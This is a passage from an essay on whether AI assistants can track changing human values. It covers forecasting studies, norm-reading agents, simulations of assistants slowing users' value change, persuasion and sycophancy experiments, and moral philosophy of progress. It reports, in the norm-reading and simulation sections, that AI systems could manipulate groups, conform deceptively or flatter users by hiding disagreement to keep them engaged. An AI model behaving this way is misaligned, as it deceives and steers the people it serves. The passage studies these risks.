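Ghenis suggests that the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations may be temporary, and proposes forecasting what people would value under stated conditions rather than what they will value on a particular date. In the 2024 survey, 67 per cent of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43 per cent of the poorest quarter, so acceptance might grow if everyone became richer. But he acknowledges that the gap may have other causes, such as education. Conditional forecasts are hard to check, because the conditions may never arise.

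Bigger models may not quickly solve the problem of keeping up with changing values. Feedbagel's *Scaling LLMs Improves Social Simulation Fidelity in Most Cases*, a summary of a study of 85 language models, reports that larger models simulated opinions and behaviour much better than smaller ones, but that forecasts of change over time improved more slowly with size.

### Adding past answers and events

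A model might forecast better if its developers trained it on examples of change. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, divided Chinese and American respondents to the World Values Survey into 51 groups by sex, age, education and income, and recorded each group's most common answer to each question. They trained models on how these answers changed between the 2006–07 and 2011–12 surveys, then gave them the 2011–12 answers and had them predict those of 2017–18.

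One of the models, GLM4-9B, scored 54 out of 100 on familiar questions about American groups when given only a description of who was in each group. After training, and with each group's previous answer in the prompt, it scored 76. Adding an analysis of three relevant events from the years between surveys raised the score to 80.

These gains don't show that the model could forecast change. Pi and colleagues don't report the score for simply repeating each group's previous answer. A group's most common answer can easily stay the same for six years, so repeating it might score well. The first gain may mean only that a group's last answer is a good predictor of its next one.

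Some of the recorded changes may not be real either. The American group whose answers shifted most was young women with medium education and high income. It had 11 members in the first survey, seven in the second and 18 in the third. In a group of seven, one person can easily change which answer is most common.

The models also came out years after the 2017–18 surveys, so their training data may have included the results. Someone forecasting in 2011 wouldn't have had a list of the next five years' events or known which ones would matter. The choice of events made a difference in the Chinese data, where an untrained model scored 67 without events, 72 with well-chosen events and 50 with random ones.

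*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) ruled out this kind of hindsight by using a language model trained on text published up to 2019. The researchers had it answer questions about the COVID-19 pandemic as American liberals and conservatives would. Its answers reproduced the real differences between the two sides in 84 per cent of cases, compared with about half for guessing. The model could not have predicted the virus, but once a question described the situation, existing attitudes to freedom, safety and institutions were enough to predict much of the disagreement.

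### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it.

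The same reasoning applies to values when people change them because of new ideas. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 had wanted to predict how Americans would come to judge a manager who kept touching a typist. To foresee the change fully, the forecaster would have needed the concept of sexual harassment and the arguments that later persuaded people. But anyone who had both in 1960 could have made the arguments then, taking part in the change as well as predicting it.

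Qiu and colleagues recognise a similar limit. They write that brand new concepts seem to be a primary force in moral progress and are much harder to learn from historical data than trends in existing concepts. Their test can't measure this, because they removed questions that mentioned relatively new terms or depended on a particular period. They also use the same 19 measures to describe values in all nine centuries.

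The best reply to Popper is that people can forecast a trend without foreseeing the reasons behind it. An insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing what each will die of. Someone in 2000 could have drawn a straight line through the American survey figures for 1990 and 2000 and forecast that 45 per cent would accept same-sex relations in 2010. The survey found 42 per cent, so the forecast would have been close even if the forecaster didn't know why opinions were changing.

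Ten years earlier, the same method would have failed. A line through the figures for 1973 and 1990 gives about 14 per cent for 2000, half the actual 29 per cent. A forecaster could not have predicted the faster rise from the two earlier figures. Popper anticipated this problem too, distinguishing trends from laws and pointing out that a trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade.

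Forecasts are more reliable when the cause of the change is already present, as when younger generations replace older ones. Most of the people who will be over 40 in 2050 have already formed some of their attitudes. Predictions like this are compatible with Popper's argument, which applies to the part of history that depends on new knowledge. But a forecaster can't tell in advance how large that part will be.

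A more modest approach is to map the values people might come to hold without predicting which ones they will. The philosopher John Danaher (2021) calls the systematic study of future values "axiological futurism", and his version explores a space of possible values. Developers could use such a map to check how a system would behave if acceptance of same-sex relations were 40 per cent or 80 per cent in 2040. The map can still omit the values people actually come to hold, but it doesn't commit the system to a single trend.

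### Reading the norms of a community

A system that can find out what the people around it expect has less need to forecast how their values will change. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) call this ability normative competence in *Reading the Room*. The skill of finding out which norms a community enforces stays fixed, while the norms can differ between communities. The skill still depends on a prior, but that prior is about how norms show up in people's behavior, for example when a group stops answering someone who has broken one.

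Wynn and colleagues tested the skill with 48 norms that models were unlikely to know from their training data. Some required a message of a certain length or format, and others required a made-up word, such as "brimble" in place of "because". A small language model joined two others that were discussing difficult exam questions. If its message followed the hidden norm, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it to answer. Otherwise, they replied only "No response."

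The newcomer hardly ever learned the norm when its record held only its last ten discussions, which is an extreme form of discounting old evidence. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed in this set-up. Results improved considerably when the researchers added a step in which a model analyzed the group's messages and edited the newcomer's draft to fit. In some versions, this model first wrote down the norm it had inferred. Performance still varied a lot with the model and the kind of norm.

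The main weakness was that the models mistook group members' unenforced habits for norms. In one example, the only norm was to include a certain symbol, but individual members also used another symbol and two odd words. The model inferred that every message had to contain all four. In general, the models that followed the norm best also copied irrelevant habits the most. Methods that used information about which messages the group had rejected reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

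Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a downside. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave group members time-consuming habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children in similar experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The models mostly kept copying, ran short of space and did worse at both the norm and the exam questions. The strongest model's performance on both fell by more than half.

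These norms are deliberately arbitrary, which helps separate learning from memory but makes the task unlike most of moral life. A new employee can often guess why a workplace rule exists, but nobody could guess why a group says "brimble". Models might do better with norms that have a purpose, but real groups are less consistent than two programs that enforce a rule every time.

In the town, a norm-reading assistant could notice a reversal within weeks, long before a survey organisation published it. But what it learned would depend heavily on whom it met. If most residents approved of stay-at-home fathers but the assistant worked for a club whose members didn't, it would learn the club's norm. It would also learn only the norms people enforce, which can differ from what they privately think.

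The skill is just as useful for fitting into a bad community as into a good one. In 1955, an assistant would have learned from the silence at the school gate to disapprove of the father. If the staff of a sales office shun anyone who tells customers about refunds, an assistant there would learn to keep quiet about refunds. It might also copy one employee's insulting jokes, which the others tolerate but don't expect of anyone. Wynn and colleagues did not test harmful norms, but they warn that better norm-reading could help systems manipulate online groups or conform deceptively.

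A norm-reading agent therefore needs some other basis for deciding when not to follow the norms it observes. A prior learned from stories could supply one, since many stories condemn cheating customers. But if that prior came from the 1950s children's stories, it could also stop the assistant from accepting that the father's neighbours now approve of him.

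## Can a static system slow value change in the people who use it?

An assistant that gives answers critical of stay-at-home fathers in 2025 is out of date, but it may do little harm beyond giving bad advice. A father can ignore the advice, and his neighbours may never hear about it. The assistant slows value change only if some of those neighbours go on disapproving of him because their own assistants keep giving them similar answers.

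In 2021, researchers warned that language models could slow value change. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues pointed out that social movements change how people talk, while a model trained on older text keeps the older, less inclusive language. They called this danger "value-lock". Later that year, Laura Weidinger and colleagues warned in *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* that a model trained at one moment could entrench norms that would otherwise have been temporary. Neither paper measured whether models slow value change in the people who use them.

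### Users pulled towards their past

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind mathematically modelled the worry that a static system could slow value change in its users. They simulated 1,000 people with personal assistants. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and draws the user back towards those recorded values.

The model has three main quantities. $E$ stands for the surroundings, or more exactly for the values that would serve a person best in present conditions. $V$ is what the user values, and $M$ is the assistant's record of it. Each is a list of 60 numbers in the simulations, but a single number is enough to show how the model works. Without the influence of friends and random experimentation, the changes at each step are

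$$\dot V=w(E-V)+\alpha(M-V)$$

$$\dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

Here $w$ is how fast the user learns from the surroundings, $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its record. The paper's default values are 0.05 for $w$ and 0.1 for both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Suppose the surroundings move by $v=0.002$ in the same direction at every step.

After a while, the user and the record move at that speed too, each a constant distance behind. To move by 0.002 a step, a record that closes a tenth of its gap each time has to be 0.02 behind the user. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by a tenth of 0.02, or 0.002 a step. The user still moves forward by 0.002, so the surroundings must be pulling with a force of 0.004. Since users close a twentieth of their gap at each step, that gap must be 0.08. Without the assistant, a force of 0.002 would be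 enough and the gap would be 0.04. In general,

$$E-V=\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

Tomašev and colleagues don't report what happens under steady drift if the assistant never updates its record, but their equations cover the case. With $\lambda=0$, the record stays where it started. The user is drawn towards the moving surroundings with a strength of 0.05 and towards the fixed record with a strength of 0.1, and so moves at

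$$\frac{w}{w+\alpha}=\frac{0.05}{0.15}=\frac13$$

of the speed of the surroundings. The gap grows for as long as the surroundings keep moving. If changed circumstances would have raised approval of stay-at-home fathers from 5 to 75 per cent, it would reach only about 28 per cent.

| Assistant | How far the user is behind the surroundings |
|---|---|
| No pull | 0.04 |
| Pull, with an updated record | 0.08 |
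| The same, with the assistant also filtering half of what the user learns | 0.18 |
| Pull, with a frozen record | 1.34 after 1,000 steps, and growing |

The third row extends the model so that people learn about the world partly through their assistants. Another extension adds a fixed list of values, chosen by the developer, that pulls the assistant's record towards the list. A prior learned from old stories could serve as such a list. If the list and the user's current values pull on the record equally strongly, users follow their surroundings at half speed, according to the equations.

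For assistants that developers update from time to time, the equations also give the extra delay for the user, which is $\alpha/w$ multiplied by the average age of the assistant's information. With the default values, information that is two years old would delay users by four years. If the assistant's pull were a tenth as strong as that of the surroundings, the delay would be about ten weeks. The delay therefore depends mostly on $\alpha/w$, a ratio that the paper sets by hand.

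### After a sudden change

Conditions can also change abruptly, as in a war or after an invention. Tomašev and colleagues moved the surroundings by 0.8 units all at once and counted the steps until users had regained 90 per cent of their earlier average payoff. Recovery took longer when the assistant's pull was stronger, and much longer when the pull was above 0.25 and the updating rate was below 0.1.

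In a second test, the jump was 1.5 units and the run lasted 150 steps. Users with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with a pull of 0.5 stayed far behind their surroundings and kept using their assistants heavily because user and assistant still agreed, a pattern the paper calls a trust trap.

The paper proves that the effect of any single jump fades as long as the record updates at all, although it describes the second group as trapped. With the default learning rates and a pull of 0.5, about 37 per cent of the gap remains after 120 steps and 2 per cent after 500. With a frozen record, users would move one eleventh of the way to the new conditions and stay there. In this model, a slow assistant delays people, but they eventually catch up unless the assistant is frozen or has some fixed values.

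### What the equations take for granted

The model defines the best values as those that fit the surroundings, so it counts every adaptation as an improvement and every delay as a loss. If a society became crueller, the model would score people who were slow to join in as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and note that attachment to past values could protect people when, for example, human rights are being eroded.

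They also prove that under steady drift, users do best when the assistant's pull is as close to zero as possible. This is unsurprising, because the assistant in the model has no information except its user's past. A real assistant could tell a neighbour who disapproves of stay-at-home fathers how those fathers' children turn out, which might change the neighbour's mind sooner.

For the same reason, the model's assistants can only pull people backwards. A language model's views, though, come mostly from its training rather than from a record of one user. A language model frozen in 2020 would be behind a student in 2040 but ahead of a man who formed his opinions in 1960 and never revised them, so it might slow the student down and bring the older man forward.

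The gap doubles only if the surroundings always move in the same direction. In the paper's simulations, the surroundings take random steps, and the two equations give a typical gap of about 0.006 without the assistant and 0.0085 with it, an increase of a third. The increase is smaller because random steps partly cancel out, which makes past values a better guide to future ones.

The pull also stays equally strong however little people use the assistant. The paper has a formula for use, in which people rely on an assistant less as its record departs from their values:

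$$P=e^{-\gamma (V-M)^2}$$

With $\gamma$ at its default of 5, this formula implies that the user with the frozen assistant would consult it only about 11 per cent of the time after 1,000 steps, but the assistant's pull would be as strong as if use had not fallen. If the pull weakened in line with use, the gap would peak at about 0.42 and then shrink to 0.04, because the user would have almost stopped using the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues consider assistants that hide part of the mismatch by agreeing with their users. This flattery could keep people using the assistant for longer, and if it hid 90 per cent of the mismatch, the gap would peak at about 1.25.

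The basic model assumes that people's surroundings change regardless of what people think. This is unrealistic, because social norms consist largely of what people think, and it may make the problem look smaller than it is. In an extension of the model, institutions also follow the average user. If they do so at a rate of 0.05, outside pressure that would otherwise move society by 0.002 a step moves it by 0.001 without assistants and by about 0.0007 with them.

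With frozen assistants, society's values stop changing under the same equations, 0.06 units from where they started. The fixed records hold back the users, who in turn hold back their institutions. This is the nearest the model comes to value lock-in, the entrenchment of values against later experience and argument. It happens only if everyone uses a frozen assistant indefinitely and the assistant's pull never weakens.

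Nothing in the paper was fitted to data from real users, and a step has no fixed length in days or years. The equations show which features of an assistant would matter, but not how large the effect is.

### When retraining closes the loop

Retraining reduces the delay in this model because it keeps the assistant's information up to date. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how retraining could also do harm. It considers a group of people who each estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. Everyone tells a shared assistant what they believe, and it combines the answers and reports the result back to them.

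The people in this model treat the assistant's answer as independent evidence, although it consists partly of what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report back with too much confidence. The assistant learns from these overconfident reports and passes them on again.

Let $a$ be the weight the assistant gives to each person's belief and $b$ the weight each person gives to the assistant's. If there are $N-1$ people, the loop feeds on itself when

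$$(N-1)\,a\,b>1$$

With 100 people and weights of 0.11, the product is 1.21, so evidence gains 21 per cent in weight on each round trip. Chance errors in the first few measurements soon outweigh everything people observe later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With weights of 0.09, the product is 0.81, so evidence loses weight on each round trip and the group finds the truth.

An assistant that never learned from its users would have an $a$ of zero and could not start this loop. Freezing the assistant is the worst case in the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, but it prevents this loop entirely. Developers who retrain often to avoid the problem in those equations could start the loop, unless they can tell which opinions their own system has influenced. ProgressGym's Coevolve task had a similar two-way influence, but with simulated people.

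The threshold may be harder to cross with millions of users than it looks, because, as Qiu, He and colleagues point out, people give less weight to each person in a large crowd than to a friend. The model also assumes a true value that the group could find. People may disagree about whether moral questions have one, and a group that converges on an answer is not necessarily wrong.

To see how the loop might work in ordinary language, the researchers had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority was presented as an expert but got its opinions from the group. The four topics came from an online debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. Over 200 rounds, opinions on each topic converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

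These simulated people were copies of one language model. They were told how much to trust the authority and never received new evidence. Real people differ more and hear from other sources, so they would probably converge less readily than the simulation suggests.

### A year of real conversations

Qiu, He and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree with related concepts on neighbouring branches, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered only concepts about morality, politics or religion.

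The range of these concepts narrowed over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but widened in those with GPT-3.5. The evidence is clearer around the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. The researchers could test three such dates, and the trend in diversity turned downwards at each one. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, although only two of the results were statistically significant.

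The researchers describe this as partial support for their hypothesis and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may have been better at certain tasks, so people used it for a narrower range of things. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also poor evidence of what they value, since someone who spends a month asking about tax policy still has opinions about divorce. The study mainly contributes a way to look for the loop in real use, and companies with longer records could use it to get more convincing results.

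### How much do assistants change people's minds?

The best evidence about people comes from experiments with single conversations, usually with a system instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept 36 to 42 per cent of the initial change in their opinions.

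A later study followed people for longer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered again five to ten months later, the average effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This was still statistically detectable, but the effect of human persuaders had disappeared.

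One conversation therefore has little effect after most of a year. But a personal assistant could influence its user every day, and these experiments don't show whether repeated small effects would add up, level off or provoke resistance. Opinions about a policy may also be easier to change than values people have held since childhood.

Systems can influence people without being told to persuade them. Frantzi and Hogan (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. Models told to argue for or against feminism moved opinions in the assigned direction, with larger shifts in favour. A model with no assigned side also made people more favourable to feminism. A disapproving assistant might unintentionally have the opposite effect, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that assistants will always move people towards older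 values.

Ordinary chatbot advice may even move people away from their first opinions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how much to donate or invest, and recorded their initial leanings before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them and offered 63 per cent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, the advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. A chatbot instructed to be more flattering reduced this effect but didn't push people further apart than they would have been without one.

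Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the reverse, that the chatbot would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in its answers outweighed the flattery. The result is good evidence against the idea that an agreeable assistant must keep people's views as they are. However, the chatbot had no long record of its users, and most of the decisions were economic.

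A much smaller study supports the same conclusion. According to *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 33 per cent of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that reinforced it, about the same as the 31 per cent with a balanced chatbot. The figure was 59 per cent with a chatbot that always disagreed. The study had only 83 participants, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the reinforcing and balanced chatbots.

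Tomašev and colleagues also assume that people are more open to influence from an assistant that matches their values, but the evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 participants rated assistants that shared their opinions as more trustworthy and persuasive. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured changes in opinion and found that giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased the change by less than half a percentage point on average. People may enjoy talking to a like-minded assistant without changing their minds much.

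### Can users and developers correct the system?

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found signs that people with extreme views held those views more firmly when a chatbot opposed them. An assistant that scolded committed supporters of stay-at-home fathers might therefore strengthen their support. The equations for a steady pull don't allow for this effect.

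Users can correct only what they notice, though. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 British adults received AI-written versions of their own political opinions and could edit the text until it was right. They made changes only 23 per cent of the time, mostly small ones. In interviews for *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with AI suggestions felt fully in control and did not notice that the suggestions were steering what they wrote. If the suggestions came from an old model, its norms could enter people's letters and essays without anyone debating them.

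A more reliable remedy is for developers to replace the model. The WildChat website used three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 in about a year. At that pace, nobody uses a frozen model long enough to fall far behind because of it. But a new version helps only if its values are newer too, and a developer could improve a model's reasoning every few months while training it on the same old stories about right and wrong.

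### Scriptures and constitutions

People have lived with fixed texts for much longer than with software, and their values have changed anyway. The Bible's passages on lending stayed the same while Christians changed their minds about interest. In the sixteenth century, John Calvin read them as forbidding the exploitation of the poor, not every charge for a loan. The US Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment has guaranteed "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court allowed racial segregation under those words in 1896 and ruled against it in public schools in 1954.

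People could reinterpret a frozen model in a similar way if they treated it as a text. They could ask a language model for the best case against its verdict, or explain what has changed since its training and ask again. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier allows much less of this because it returns only a label.

But a text needs readers to apply it, and each generation brings new ones. A frozen model applies its own norms to each case, so it is more like a constitution whose first judges never retire. None of the Supreme Court justices of 1896 were still on the Court in 1954. If those justices had stayed and decided every new case, the same amendment might have protected segregation for much longer.

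Even with new judges, the change took 58 years. The Constitution can also be amended, but an amendment normally needs the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states. Fixed texts can therefore slow change considerably without stopping it, and how much they slow it depends on who may reinterpret or replace them. For an assistant, that is usually the company that owns it, and the people whose values have changed may have no say.

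## Should a system follow every change in values?

A system that slows value change does harm only if the change would have been for the better. Suppose an assistant was trained in 1850 on newspapers, sermons and laws from the American South, and never updated. If someone asked it about a neighbour who had sheltered a runaway slave, it would call the neighbour a thief, and it would still do so in 1900, 35 years after the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. An assistant retrained every year would have changed its answer.

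If an assistant had been trained on German newspapers and laws in 1928 and retrained every year, its new training text after the Nazis took power in 1933 would have contained more and more propaganda against Jews and hardly any criticism of it. By 1938 the assistant would have been advising people not to buy from a Jewish shopkeeper. A copy left as it was in 1928 would have had the prejudices of 1928, but it would have given much better advice.

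Both retrained assistants followed their societies closely, so both would score well on change accuracy. But we want a system that behaves like the retrained assistant in the first case and like the frozen one in the second, so accurate tracking can't be the only aim.

### From what people value to what is right

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume is famous for the view that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)* explains it, nobody can simply deduce a moral obligation from statements of fact. If 62 per cent of a town approves of stay-at-home fathers, it doesn't follow that an assistant should approve of them too, unless we add a premise such as "an assistant should share the majority's opinion". But the same premise would have required the German assistant to support the boycott.

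Philosophers disagree about what the missing premise should be, because they disagree about what makes a moral judgement correct.

Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes. On their view a prior should be about those facts, with people's judgements as evidence. A whole society can be wrong, as the slaveholding South was. Spizzirri notes that realism would make alignment an estimation problem, but that realists disagree radically about which moral facts there are. The estimate also depends on how good the evidence is. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, that falls to about 2 per cent. People's judgements may also not be independent, as in Germany in 1938, where people were reading the same propaganda.

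Relativists think a judgement is right or wrong only relative to some set of standards, usually a society's. On this view, a prior should capture those standards, and a model makes a mistake if it describes or applies them wrongly. The 1850 assistant was therefore right about the South of 1850 and became wrong when the standards changed. A relativist can condemn the persecution of German Jews by the standards of another society, including the relativist's own, but can't say that German standards became worse in any further sense. It also matters whose opinions make up a society's standards, because German Jews belonged to German society until the majority decided to exclude them.

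Constructivists think the correct judgements are those that people would reach through a suitable procedure of reasoning. In John Rawls's version, people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Few would choose slavery if they might turn out to be slaves. On this view, a prior should capture the judgements people would reach through the procedure, and a judgement they would reject is mistaken. Critics reply that whoever designs the procedure has already put some values into it, such as the idea that everyone's interests count equally.

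### Progress or the road that led to us

Moral progress here means a change in values that is an improvement by some stated standard, and most people would call abolition an example. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell concentrate on one kind, in which people extend moral concern to those they used to exclude. They call this inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. The University of Arizona Freedom Center's summary of the book describes an "adaptively plastic" capacity, meaning that evolution left people able to include or exclude outsiders depending on their circumstances.

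Buchanan and Powell list the conditions that favour exclusion: physical insecurity, a high risk of infectious disease, fierce competition between groups, and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation. Moral gains can erode if these conditions return. They can also erode if enough people merely believe that they face such threats, and propagandists can exploit this.

This theory helps to explain why reversals happen. It also implies that a system that followed every change in values would withdraw its concern for outsiders when they were most in danger. But explaining when inclusive morality spreads doesn't show that inclusive morality is better than the alternative, so Buchanan and Powell have to argue for that separately.

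The philosopher Philip Kitcher looks for a standard in how people change their values. *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes his aim as making moral progress "more systematic and sure-footed". In his method, people first identify a situation as morally problematic and then look for a solution they can justify to one another. Everyone affected should have a say. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) uses his theory to test whether adopting a better method might itself be moral progress, not only a means to it.

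Kitcher's standard distinguishes the two opening cases well. Defenders of slavery kept enslaved people out of the discussion, and abolition became more likely as former slaves such as Frederick Douglass won an audience. The Nazis drove Jews out of journalism, the universities and the civil service, so the people with the most to lose had less and less chance to object. The standard rests on the moral premise that everyone affected should be heard, which many slaveholders would have rejected, but this is a more modest premise than a full list of correct values.

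A sceptic will say that we call these changes progress because they led to our own values. Suppose a society's values move one unit a year along a line, each time in a random direction. The values at two dates would typically differ by the square root of the number of years between those dates. Looking back, people would typically find the values of a century ago ten units from their own and those of 25 years ago only five. Random changes would therefore look to them like steady progress towards the truth.

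This is a good reason to give no weight to whether a change brought people closer to our own views. But it doesn't undermine reasons that people could have given before the change. Eighteenth-century abolitionists argued that slaves suffered terribly and had agreed to none of it, and that argument didn't depend on what anyone would think in 2026. Having a standard isn't enough by itself, though. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as better performance on a fixed moral objective, and explicitly leaves open which objective is correct. A racist state that became better at persecution would also be improving by its own objective.

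### Hanson's worry about drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much recent cultural change has no such justification. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he lists changes he has seen in his lifetime. Parents are expected to give children far more attention, people marry after establishing a career instead of before, and religion, patriotism and militarism have declined. Acceptance of gay and transgender people has grown. He observes that Americans won't switch to metric units, yet they have let their values change quickly with nobody in charge of choosing or evaluating the changes.

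Hanson argues that most possible cultures would work badly, and that ours started out functional because cultures that worked badly centuries ago tended to die out. He thinks this selection has weakened, so values now drift from that starting point with nothing to guide them. He also remembers hearing the arguments for the new values long ago, when people rejected them.

Hanson also sees a puzzle for decision theory. In the standard theory, new information changes an agent's beliefs but never its basic values. So if people adopt new values sensibly, those "values" must be means to something deeper that stays the same. One candidate he considers is the wish for respect from one's associates. A system built to serve that wish would copy whatever prestigious people approved of, and Hanson agrees that this can't guide a whole society.

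In *Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument*, an online exchange, one side argues that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it. A critic answers that this argument isn't an outside view, because people judge the loss of their culture to be bad only by that culture's own values. The sceptic's point about progress therefore applies to decline too, and we may call a change decay because it moves away from our own values.

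Selection is also a poor guide to what is good. It favours cultures that survive and spread, even by conquest, and slavery lasted for thousands of years under it. Some recent change has also been guided. The women who settled on the term "sexual harassment" had compared their experiences and worked out what was wrong. Hanson is more convincing when he says that changes in values get little evaluation. The survey evidence suggests that many attitudes change because younger generations replace older ones, which can happen without anyone being persuaded. A system that followed such changes automatically would spread them faster without anyone checking them.

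### Current values and considered values

The simplest proposal is to serve whatever values people have now, but those values are hard to identify. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in traits such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, and six pairs appeared in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice was difficult.

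Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler way of deciding, while others' choices varied for no clear reason. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but the choices alone don't show whether reflection or tiredness caused a change.

Another proposal is to serve the values people would have after thinking them through. In the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person compares their judgements about cases with their general principles and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. The neighbour who disapproves of a stay-at-home father might hold the principle that men should earn the money, but also admire a widower who gave up his job to raise three children. These views are hard to reconcile, so she may decide that what matters is whether the children are well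 looked after. In wide reflective equilibrium, she would also consider relevant theories and facts, such as how children raised by stay-at-home fathers fare.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends this method for revising the principles that developers give to language models. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence about what a system should do, not as the final standard. The paper suggests that language models could help people search for an equilibrium, but warns that fluent language does not prove moral reliability.

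The main objection is that people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria. A committed Nazi could make his principles and judgements consistent by dropping whatever sympathy he had left. Wide equilibrium makes this harder, though perhaps not impossible, because he would also have to face the evidence against his racial theories.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed a more ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be, then act on the wishes they shared. This differs from forecasting future values, since people in 2060 may be worse informed than people today. Such a system would probably have favoured abolition before most voters did, because many defences of slavery relied on false beliefs.

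Nobody knows how to compute what improved versions of people would want, and nobody can check an answer with them because they don't exist. Their wishes may conflict. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. The order in which people learned things might also change the values they ended up with.

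### Past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew starts from the selves a person actually has over a lifetime. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that someone whose values will change should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value:

$$V(o)=w_{\text{past}}\,u_{\text{past}}(o)+w_{\text{now}}\,u_{\text{now}}(o)+w_{\text{future}}\,u_{\text{future}}(o)$$

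Here $o$ is an option together with its consequences, each $u$ is how highly one self values it, and the weights sum to 1. Suppose a man is deciding whether to stay at home with his small children. His younger self cared mostly about a career. If he stays at home, he will come to love it, and if he keeps working, he will be fairly content with that. The scores are invented:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self after this choice |
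|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Keep working | 8 | 6 | 7 |

With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, staying at home scores 5.9 and working scores 6.5. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, staying at home scores 7.1 and working scores 6.8. If the past self keeps its weight of 0.1, the answer switches when the future self's weight reaches one half. An assistant could easily do this arithmetic, but it would still need the weights.

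L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. Before it happens, people can't know what it will be like for them, so they can't sensibly say how much they will value it. A man deciding whether to stay at home with his child could ask fathers who have done so, but they have been through the change themselves, and their enthusiasm may be one of its effects.

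*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also objects that averaging over separate selves ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person. A man who keeps a promise he made at 20 usually thinks of it as his own promise, not a stranger's. The method is even riskier for societies. A German in 1933 who gave a high weight to the values of 1938 would have counted the results of propaganda as support for that propaganda.

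### Eight notions of alignment

The future self's vote causes more trouble if the assistant can influence who that self will be. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem formally. They extended the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move the world from state to state and earn rewards. In their version, an action can change the person as well:

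$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

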